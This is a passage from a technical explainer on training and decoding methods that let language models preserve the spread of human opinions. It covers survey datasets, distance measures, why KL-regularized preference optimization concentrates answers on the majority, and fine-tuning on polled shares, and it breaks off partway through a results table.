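# Training and decoding methods that preserve the spread of human views in language models

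## What it means for a language model to keep the spread of human views

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers turn such models into chat assistants by training them further, in large part on people's judgments of which answers are better. These assistants tend to give one answer to a contested question, even though a group of people would give several. Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to train or run models so that their output still reflects this disagreement, but they do not all mean the same thing by "reflects".

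In December 2018 a US polling organization put questions about the country's future to 2,524 American adults, for Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline*. One item asked what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending for education, if the goal was a better life for future generations. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the shares, which rounding leaves at 99.9% in total:

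- 53.8% chose option A, "a top priority"
- 34.0% chose option B, "important, but not a top priority"
- 8.2% chose option C, which ranks it lower
- 3.9% chose option D, "should not be done"

Suppose someone asks three models this question a hundred times each. The first answers "a top priority" every time. This is the most common human answer, but the views of the other 46% never appear. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that outputs vary less than the answers of the people they should represent. The second model answers "a top priority" about 54 times, "important, but not a top priority" about 34 times, and "should not be done" about four times. Each user still gets only one answer, so the spread shows only across many conversations. The third model gives the same reply every time, but that reply sets out all four positions, so every user sees that people disagree.

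### Three aims, and the need to name a population

The second and third models both keep something that the first one loses. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named the aims behind them. A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is, which describes the second model. The third model is meant to have Overton pluralism, which means that a response sets out all the reasonable answers. The term comes from the "Overton window" of ideas that a public finds acceptable. The paper also names steerable pluralism, which means that a model can faithfully take a specified perspective. For example, a model told to answer from the standpoint of someone who wants a smaller federal government should give the answer that follows from that standpoint.

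All three require difficult decisions. An Overton response needs a rule for what counts as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. On the education item, "should not be done" would meet a 3% threshold but not a 5% one. Steering needs a list of permitted perspectives, and broad labels can encourage stereotypes. A distributional model reproduces harmful opinions at the rate at which people hold them, and its randomness is a drawback where a model's behavior must be tightly controlled.

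A distributional target also needs a named population, and the choice of population can matter more than anything a method does afterwards. Pew Research Center's *Worries, priorities and potential problem-solvers* (2019) reports that 54% of all adults called education spending a top priority, compared with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans (both including people who lean toward the party). A model that matches the national figure exactly is 12 points off for Democrats and 18 points off for Republicans. It's not obvious which population a general assistant with users everywhere should match, and Sorensen and colleagues leave that question open.

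A model can also match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still matches the overall share of 50% exactly, but it is off by 60 points for each group. They add that the survey shares are estimates. For a simple random sample of 2,524 people, the margin of error on a share near 54% is about plus or minus two points, so a one-point difference between two methods on this item would mean very little.

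### How a model comes to have a distribution of answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score (a logit, written z) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1 by dividing exp(z_i), for each token i, by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. If a prompt contains the education question with its lettered options and ends in "Answer:", the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescaled to sum to 1, are the model's distribution over the four answers. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In an example from Jo, the probability of "umbrella" is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" after "um".

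Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing all logits by a number called the temperature. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and those above 1 flatten it.

If a model's probabilities for A to D equal the survey shares exactly, sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the survey. At temperature 0.5 the shares become 70.0, 28.0, 1.6 and 0.4%, and at temperature 2 they become 40.7, 32.4, 15.9 and 11.0%. Greedy decoding returns A every time, so a model can have the whole spread in its probabilities and show none of it in its answers. Jo points out that temperature never changes the order of the options. If a model gives C a higher probability than A, no temperature will put A first.

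The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so pretraining pushes a model towards the spread of views in its text. However, the people who wrote that text are not a random sample of any country's adults. Base models are also awkward to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then produces fragments of web text about executive orders, plant breeders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further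 training, answers in two sentences and stops.

That further training is called post-training, and two of its stages matter most for opinions. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the token-by-token loss but uses example outputs that show how an assistant should respond. In preference optimization, people (or other models) compare two whole answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers by how much people would probably like them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches a specific response, while preference training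 conveys which of several responses is better. Judgments of which response is better don't take into account how common each response is among people, which is one reason why preference optimization narrows the spread.

### Measuring the gap between a model and a population

To compare a model's distribution Q with a target distribution P, researchers mostly use one of three quantities.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all answers y. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the collapsed model on the education item, the differences are 46.2, 34.0, 8.2 and 3.9 points, which sum to 92.3 and give a distance of 0.46. This means 46% of the model's answers would have to change for it to match the survey.

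Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on the older Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)). Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to an answer that some people chose, as the collapsed model does with three answers out of four. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q), which is above zero wherever either of them is: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M). The square root of this divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Papers use similar names for the two, and Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which one they report and which logarithm base they use.

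Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the answers are. If the four options sit at positions 1 to 4, the distance between two distributions is the smallest possible total of probability moved times steps moved when turning one into the other. Turning the collapsed model's distribution into the survey's requires moving 34.0 percentage points one step, 8.2 points two steps and 3.9 points three steps. The total is 34.0 + 16.4 + 11.7 = 62.1, a distance of 0.62.

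The table gives both worked measures for the collapsed model and for three other hypothetical models.

| Model's shares for A / B / C / D | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 (collapsed) | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 (all options equal) | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 33.8 / 54.0 / 8.2 / 3.9 (20 points moved from A to B) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 33.8 / 34.0 / 8.2 / 23.9 (20 points moved from A to D) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

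The last two rows show why Wasserstein distance suits ordered options. Mistaking "top priority" for "important" is a smaller error than mistaking it for "should not be done", but total variation distance is the same for both. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) chose Wasserstein distance for this reason in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Total variation is the natural choice when answers have no order. Jo uses it for questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as one that asks for something people read besides books, because there is no meaningful distance between answers like "magazines" and "road signs".

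In the first two rows, the model that spreads its answers evenly is closer to the public than the collapsed model by total variation, but further away by Wasserstein distance. Whether one method beats another can therefore depend on the measure. Neither measure singles out answers that have vanished, so the distance can be small even when a minority view is missing.

### Two survey datasets and what they first showed

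Most tests of these methods draw on two collections of survey questions from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions (1,506 in the version Jo uses) on subjects from guns to religion, and it gives the share of US adults who chose each answer, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. They computed a model's distribution from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, leaving out any option to refuse. To get their alignment score, they divided the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one by its largest possible value (3, for four options), subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over questions.

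The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's models with human-feedback training matched the public less closely than its base models did, and text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. All nine models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

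On the education item alone, the collapsed model would score 1 − 0.62/3, or 0.79, even though it always gives the same answer. Text-davinci-003's scores of 0.66 to 0.72 across ideological groups are therefore worse than they sound.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach across countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues scored the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. They tested one Anthropic model, whose size they do not state, after RLHF and training on a written set of principles. By default, its answers were closest to those of the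 United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

Steering the same model toward another country's views mostly replaced one collapse with another. Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and by default the model gave "morally unacceptable" 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9% and "morally acceptable" got 0.5%. This overstated Russian disapproval, since about 31% of Russians in the survey chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable". Asking in Russian, without naming the country, left the answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

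Nobody would deploy these models now, and the results for newer ones are partly different. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) scored newer models on OpinionQA by having them write a percentage for each answer option (a stated distribution). A version of Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 92.1 for people over 65, so the age gap had almost closed. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, scored 68.9 and 62.1 for the same groups.

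The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters are separate from the distribution it states, however, and they remain concentrated. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared models with people on the World Values Survey using entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and rises as the shares even out. Entropy averaged 0.77 for people and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the token probabilities of the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. None of the three is a frontier model of 2026, and researchers can run this test only where a developer exposes token probabilities.

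### Where to intervene

Researchers agree that the narrowing is real far more than they agree on where to act against it. They have proposed five places.

One possible cause of the lost spread is the objective of preference optimization. On this view, the comparisons people supply already contain the disagreement, and the training formula removes it by pushing a 54% majority towards 100%. A better formula could work with the data and pipelines that developers already have. But it can't add views that are missing from the comparisons because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, people who judge candidate answers cannot choose a view that no candidate expresses.

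Others would change the training data. The direct way to make a model match measured shares of opinion is to train it on those shares, since cross-entropy loss is already lowest when the match is exact. Sorensen and colleagues suggested this in 2024, along with adding pretraining text from the target population, but doubted whether the training would carry over to new questions. This doubt is central because surveys cover a tiny fraction of what people ask an assistant.

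A third group of papers attributes the problem to the reward model. Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to all raters and treats their disagreement as noise. These papers instead model the disagreement, using a separate reward for each group of raters, a mixture of rewards, or several objectives with adjustable weights. Many of these methods infer the groups from the raters' comparisons alone, and a cluster that predicts comparisons well may not correspond to any real community.

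Another approach is to use several models instead of fitting everyone into one. Modular Pluralism, a system from 2024, uses a set of community models whose outputs another model combines. For a survey question, the combination can be a weighted average. For example, if one community model puts 66% on "top priority" and another puts 36%, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the national 54%. The community models can still be inspected, and the weights are easy to change. But Jo objects that the approach relies on each model representing its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. Changing the weights also can't add the views of a community that has no model.

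The last place to intervene is when the model answers, by changing the prompt or the decoding and leaving the parameters as they are. This takes the fewest resources and lets the target change from one question to the next, and prompting works even on models whose parameters the developer keeps private. The approach depends on the spread of views surviving post-training, even though ordinary use doesn't bring it out. If post-training has erased the spread, sampling can still make the answers more varied, but it can't recover how common each view is, such as the 4% of Americans who would not raise education spending at all.

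## Changing the preference objective so that a majority does not become near-unanimity

The case for blaming the objective of preference optimization, the quantity that training maximizes, rests on a calculation. Under the standard assumptions, the usual objective turns a 60/40 split among raters into near-unanimity.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers A is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. For this probability to be 60%, r_A must exceed r_B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. At this stage, the 60/40 split can still be recovered from the gap between the rewards.

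The next stage adjusts the language model to earn more reward. If it simply maximized the average reward, the minority would disappear. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of raters who prefer one answer by 51% to 49%. That answer has a slightly higher reward, so the model gets the best average by giving it every time. Developers also have a more practical reason to hold training back: as Lambert explains, the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a model can over-optimize it. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is then

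average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π, called the policy, is the distribution over answers of the model in training, π_ref is the reference model's distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy that maximizes this objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, training multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a small β makes that growth much steeper.

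Suppose the reference model gives A and B 50% each. After training, the odds of A over B are exp(0.405/β), which equals 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5, and the model answers A 60% of the time, like the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the 10th power, or about 58, and the model answers A about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100.

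The same formula extends to more than two answers if each answer's reward reflects the share of people who like it best. For the education question from the Pew survey, 53.8% of the public chose "a top priority" and 34.0% chose "important, but not a top priority". With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four options equal probability, the formula gives these answers probabilities of 99.0% and 1.0%. The other two options, which together drew 12% of the public, each get a probability below one in a hundred million.

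Raising β to 1 to reduce this concentration has a drawback, because a higher β also keeps the model close to the reference model, which is less well suited to what people want from an assistant (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Diverse Preference Optimization*). Collecting more preference data would not remove the concentration, because it is built into the objective (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*).

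Under the same formula, every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, and some papers treat this as reassuring. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. But a probability above zero only keeps an answer in the support, the set of possible answers. That probability could still be one in a hundred million, so low that users would almost never see the answer.

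Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward and describes the penalty as only opposing it. The formula supports the second account, because removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. The penalty's practical drawback is that developers can't use it to preserve more variety without also keeping the model closer to the reference model.

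The calculation gives a theoretical optimum, which real training can undershoot or overshoot. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Stopping early preserves some of the original spread. DPO, which has the same optimum in the two-answer case, can also overshoot. *VPO* (2024) explains, following earlier work by Azar and colleagues, that on a single comparison the DPO loss keeps widening the gap in log-probability between the two answers without limit, which weakens the pull toward the reference. The loss treats a pair judged by only one rater as unanimous, even if other raters would have disagreed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO generally has no closed-form optimum when there are many possible answers. The 98% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of the pressure toward unanimity,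 not as a prediction for a particular model.

### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

Setting β to 1 reproduced the raters' split only because the reference model was evenly balanced. Xiao and colleagues build their argument on the bias that an unbalanced reference model introduces. With β = 1, the odds after training are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model gives A 90%, the odds are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, and the trained model answers A 93% of the time. If the reference model gives A only 10%, the trained model answers A 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

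Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. When the reference model puts almost all its probability on one of two answers, the trained model does the same, almost regardless of the raters' preferences. They describe this as a loss of minority opinions, but under the formula the majority's answer can also vanish if the reference model disfavors it.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers had two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, produce two responses to each prompt in a dataset of chat conversations. The reference model's relative preference between the two responses was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers are not sure why, but they suspect differences in response length. Because token probabilities multiply, a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, regardless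 of the opinions expressed.

Their remedy starts from the desired result and works backwards. They want the trained model to give each answer the probability exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers, which is the raters' split in the two-answer case. They then ask which penalty or bonus R(π), added to the reward, makes this the optimum:

1. At the optimum, r + R(π) + π·R′(π) must be the same for every answer, or the model could gain by moving probability from one answer to another.
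2. If the model matches the raters, then r equals log π plus a constant.
3. Combining the two gives R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.
4. The solutions are R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π, and the two constants have no effect on the optimum.

Only the −log π term matters, and its average is the entropy of the model's answers. Training should therefore maximize reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy and no reference model. In the running example, the model then answers A 60% of the time, whatever probability the reference model gave A.

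Removing the reference model raised perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens it produces and usually indicates unnatural text. Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,344 for OPT-1.3B with the matching regularizer, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.5 to 7.2. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce an enormous number of strings, nearly all of them meaningless. An entropy bonus spreads probability over these strings too, and the reward model has learned nothing useful about them.

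The version they recommend applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and uses the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They measured the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B (a 29% improvement) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (41%).

These results support the method less than they appear to if the goal is to preserve the spread of views. The comparison uses a reward model trained on chat preferences and no human opinion data. Although the method was developed from an entropy bonus, the entropy of the answers fell from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama-2-7B at the setting that produced the 1.57. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold makes the model concentrate on responses that were already probable. Average answer length more than doubled, from 108 to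 254.

### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model and separate the two jobs that β does. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities: KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π). The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the model produces text that the reference model finds improbable, and the entropy H(π) is high when its answers vary. Standard training gives both the same weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives them separate ones:

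average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

When a share p of raters prefers an answer, the answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF, and setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the matching regularizer. With α = 1 and a small β, the optimum preserves the raters' shares except for a slight influence from the reference model. The table applies the formulas to the 60/40 example for three reference models.

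| Objective | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 87% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| Matching regularizer (α = 1, β = 0) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Split penalty, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Split penalty, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 96% | 72% |

The ratio α/β works like a temperature applied to whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so at high settings each step adds a risk of an odd token, and long answers become incoherent. Flattening the distribution over whole responses preserves their order of probability, so a garbled response stays less likely than a good one. Slocum and colleagues asked versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct for two-sentence stories about a doctor. The DPO version kept naming her Dr. Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 added new details but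 also fragments of computer code. The split penalty at a ratio of 2 varied the names and family members with much less garbled text.

An experiment with 500 chat prompts and 16 responses to each compared three measures of diversity against three of quality. The split penalty offered a better trade-off than DPO with raised temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and beat every sampling method tested in six. In mathematics, the benefit depended on the number of attempts. On the hardest problems of a grade-school set, a version of Mistral-7B trained with a ratio of 1.1 found a correct solution within 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO. On the easy problems, its first attempt was right 24% of the time, compared with 34% for DPO.

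However, the method did not achieve full proportionality. Quality dropped at high ratios, and Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best somewhere between standard training and α = 1. The last row of the table uses their ratio for political statements, 2, which still turns 60% into 88%. At the ratio of 1.1 from their mathematics test, the formula gives almost 98%, close to DPO's result.

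They suggest that rater error may explain the drop in quality, and such error is also a strong argument against proportional objectives in general. Raters in their chat dataset disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. When raters pick the worse answer by mistake, exaggerating the majority is useful because the majority vote of several careless raters is more reliable than any one of them. A 60/40 split should end near 100/0 if the question is about arithmetic, but perhaps not if it is about education spending. The loss receives the same numbers in both cases. Xiao and colleagues say they want matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion, but neither paper offers a way to identify them.

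### Why reversing the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called reverse KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) is called forward KL. A common rule of thumb is that reverse KL makes a model settle on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL makes it cover all of them. This suggests that swapping the order would be a simple fix.

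GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues dispute this rule in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). The distribution training aims for depends on the combination of the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. They show that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, both directions of the KL penalty tend to specify a concentrated distribution. Even training that works perfectly would then produce a collapsed model.

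With a forward penalty, the optimum is β · π_ref / (λ − r), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example, with a 50/50 reference and β = 0.1, the model answers A 89% of the time, compared with 98% under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, however, the forward penalty's share for A rises to 99%. If two answers have equal rewards, both formulas leave them in the same ratio as in the reference model. So when the reference gives one opinion 99 times as often as another that raters like just as much, neither penalty corrects the imbalance.

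In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue instead that choosing a better divergence is a neglected tool against the loss of diversity. They study training in which a program checks whether each answer is correct, which often improves a model's first attempt but makes it less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. The two positions are partly compatible, since 89% is less concentrated than 98%. But the reasoning tasks they study have correct answers, so a benefit there is little evidence that training would keep a 60% majority of raters at 60%.

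GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called MARA, which aims for uniform coverage of all high-reward answers. They report that it improved diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. They also report that it works with either direction of KL, though either one fails when used naively.

### Rewarding variety directly

Another group of methods measures how varied a model's answers are and trains it to vary them more. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, leaves the DPO loss unchanged and alters which pairs of answers go into it. Standard practice contrasts the best-scoring answer with the worst. DivPO builds each pair as follows:

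1. The model writes a pool of answers to one prompt, for example 100.
2. A reward model scores each answer.
3. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and those near the bottom form another. A setting called ρ determines how wide the groups are. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30%, the top group starts at 0.7 and the bottom group ends at 0.3.
4. From the top group, DivPO takes the most unusual answer as the preferred one. From the bottom group, it takes the most ordinary answer as the rejected one.
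5. DPO trains on the pair, which makes unusual good answers more likely and common bad answers less likely.

"Unusual" can mean improbable according to the model, made up of rare words, or rated as different by another language model. Lanchantin and colleagues tested all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model invented a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of distinct values as a share of the valid outputs from 10,000 attempts. "Online" means the model wrote new answers throughout training.

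| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| The same, after online DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |
| The same, after online DivPO (rare words) | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% |

The headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the averages of the last two rows, 54.1% and 8.5%. DivPO produced about six times as many distinct values. Scores from a separate reward model were almost the same for both.

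The second task asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's answers were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4% lower. The diversity gains shrank when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned the words into paragraph-long stories. A ρ of 10% gave about 4% more distinct words than DPO at nearly the same quality, and a ρ of 50% gave 30% more with a clear drop in quality.

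DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, 2025) builds variety into the reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a trained classifier groups those that mean the same thing. Training then multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs in meaning from the others, so an answer gets a low reward if it is either poor or repetitive. Because the classifier compares meanings rather than words, paraphrases of one idea don't count as variety. Its developers applied the method to creative writing, instruction following and competition mathematics.

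### More varied text may contain no more views

None of this shows that a model expresses a wider range of human opinion. DivPO's tests counted distinct names and words, and a model could score well on both without changing its positions. Ten essays, for example, can use different names, examples and sentence structures and still all recommend more spending on education.

Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing opinions. Their models wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz about economic and social attitudes, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ratings for the typical statement varied more with the split penalty at a ratio of 2 than with standard DPO, and about as much as with DPO at a temperature of 1.4. The researchers did not compare the ratings with those of any human population, so it's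 unclear whether the extra variation resembles real disagreement. Some of it is plainly noise, since one high-temperature response, about whether class divides people more than nationality, breaks down into unrelated words and code, and GPT-4o-mini rated it "strongly agree".

These methods also have a different aim from preserving the spread of human views. Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-quality answers to have similar probabilities, and MARA is designed for uniform coverage. This is sensible for character names. But for the education question, treating all four options as equally good would give each 25%, so "should not be done" would appear about six times as often as among the American public.

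The quality threshold can also suppress unpopular views. Suppose the four options are the candidate answers and their rewards follow the survey shares, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. With ρ at 30%, the top group contains "a top priority" and "important, but not a top priority", and the bottom group contains the other two. If the model's probabilities follow the same order, DivPO would promote the second most popular view and suppress the third. Lanchantin and colleagues did not design the method for opinions, and a different reward or threshold would change the outcome. But unless a developer chooses the reward and threshold with opinions in mind, the method widens the range among popular answers while suppressing others.

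DivPO can use any measure of variety, including one that sorts answers by the position they take. Such a measure would address the problem of surface variation, but it would not determine how often each position should appear. Matching objectives take those frequencies from raters' preferences, and a rater may prefer a response for its tone, clarity or typical wording rather than its opinion. Even a perfect matching objective would reproduce only how a particular group of raters judged particular texts, so a developer who wants to reproduce a population's beliefs needs data on those beliefs.

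## Training models to match measured distributions of opinion

Polling organizations collect data on what populations believe. If a survey finds that 54% of adults hold one view and 4% hold another, a developer can train a model on those percentages instead of inferring them from judgments about which answer reads better. People who favor this approach treat the lost spread of views as an ordinary learning problem, in which a model gives the wrong frequencies because nobody trained it on the right ones. Developers can use the standard training loss unchanged.

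### Why cross-entropy is lowest at the measured shares

Let p be the measured shares and q the model's probabilities for the same answers. The average cross-entropy loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of the population's answers. The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest only when the model matches every share. For the Pew question on education spending, the loss is 1.03 for a model that matches the public and 1.39 for one that gives each of the four options 25%. It is 2.14 for a nearly collapsed model that puts 97% on "a top priority" and 1% on each other option.

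At each training step, an answer's logit moves in proportion to p(y) − q(y), the measured share minus the model's current probability. If the survey share for "should not be done" is 3.9%, its logit rises when the model gives it 1% and falls when the model gives it 10%. The logits stop moving when p(y) equals q(y) for every answer.

Training on the majority answer alone removes this stopping point. The target for "a top priority" becomes 100%, so its logit keeps rising as long as its probability is below 100%, which produces a collapsed model. Training on individual people's answers avoids this, even though each example contains only one answer. Of a hundred respondents, about 54 give "a top priority" and about 34 "important, but not a top priority", so on average the logits move just as they would if the model were trained on the full shares.

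Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared these targets on Llama-2-7B, measuring the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of American demographic groups. The distance was 0.173 before training. Training on majority answers reduced it only to 0.163, while training on the full shares reduced it to 0.106. Filling the training set with 100 copies of each question, divided among the answers according to their shares, gave 0.107 but required much more computation.

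The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters here too. Suh and colleagues minimize KL(p‖q), as ordinary cross-entropy does. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a similar first phase of training but writes the loss in the reverse order, as KL(q‖p). Both losses are zero at a perfect match. But suppose a model has the first three education answers in the right proportions and gives "should not be done" only 0.1%. The loss is then 0.11 in the usual order and 0.035 in the reverse order. If the answer's probability falls to one in a million, the usual loss rises to 0.37 and would keep rising without limit as the probability fell further, but the reverse loss never exceeds 0.040. When a model can't fit everything, the reverse order penalizes it very little for dropping a 4% view.

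### Training on American polls

It is easy to train a model to match the share of people who chose each answer to a known question, but harder to make that training carry over to questions and groups the model has never seen.

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset for this kind of training. It has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each matching a question and a group with that group's answer shares. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel. The researchers left out the polls behind OpinionQA so that they could test on it, and they screened for questions that reword an OpinionQA item. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and are used only for testing. Each question comes with the answers of 22 groups, defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion.

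Each training prompt first identifies a group, for example through a respondent's answer that they live in the South, and then gives the survey question with lettered options. The loss compares the model's probability for each letter with the share of the group that chose that option. Training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes only a small set of added parameters.

The researchers compared the trained models with four prompting methods. Three described the group in different ways, and the fourth also showed the share of the group that chose each answer on the five most similar training questions. The table gives average Wasserstein distances, using the best of the four prompting methods for each model.

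| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
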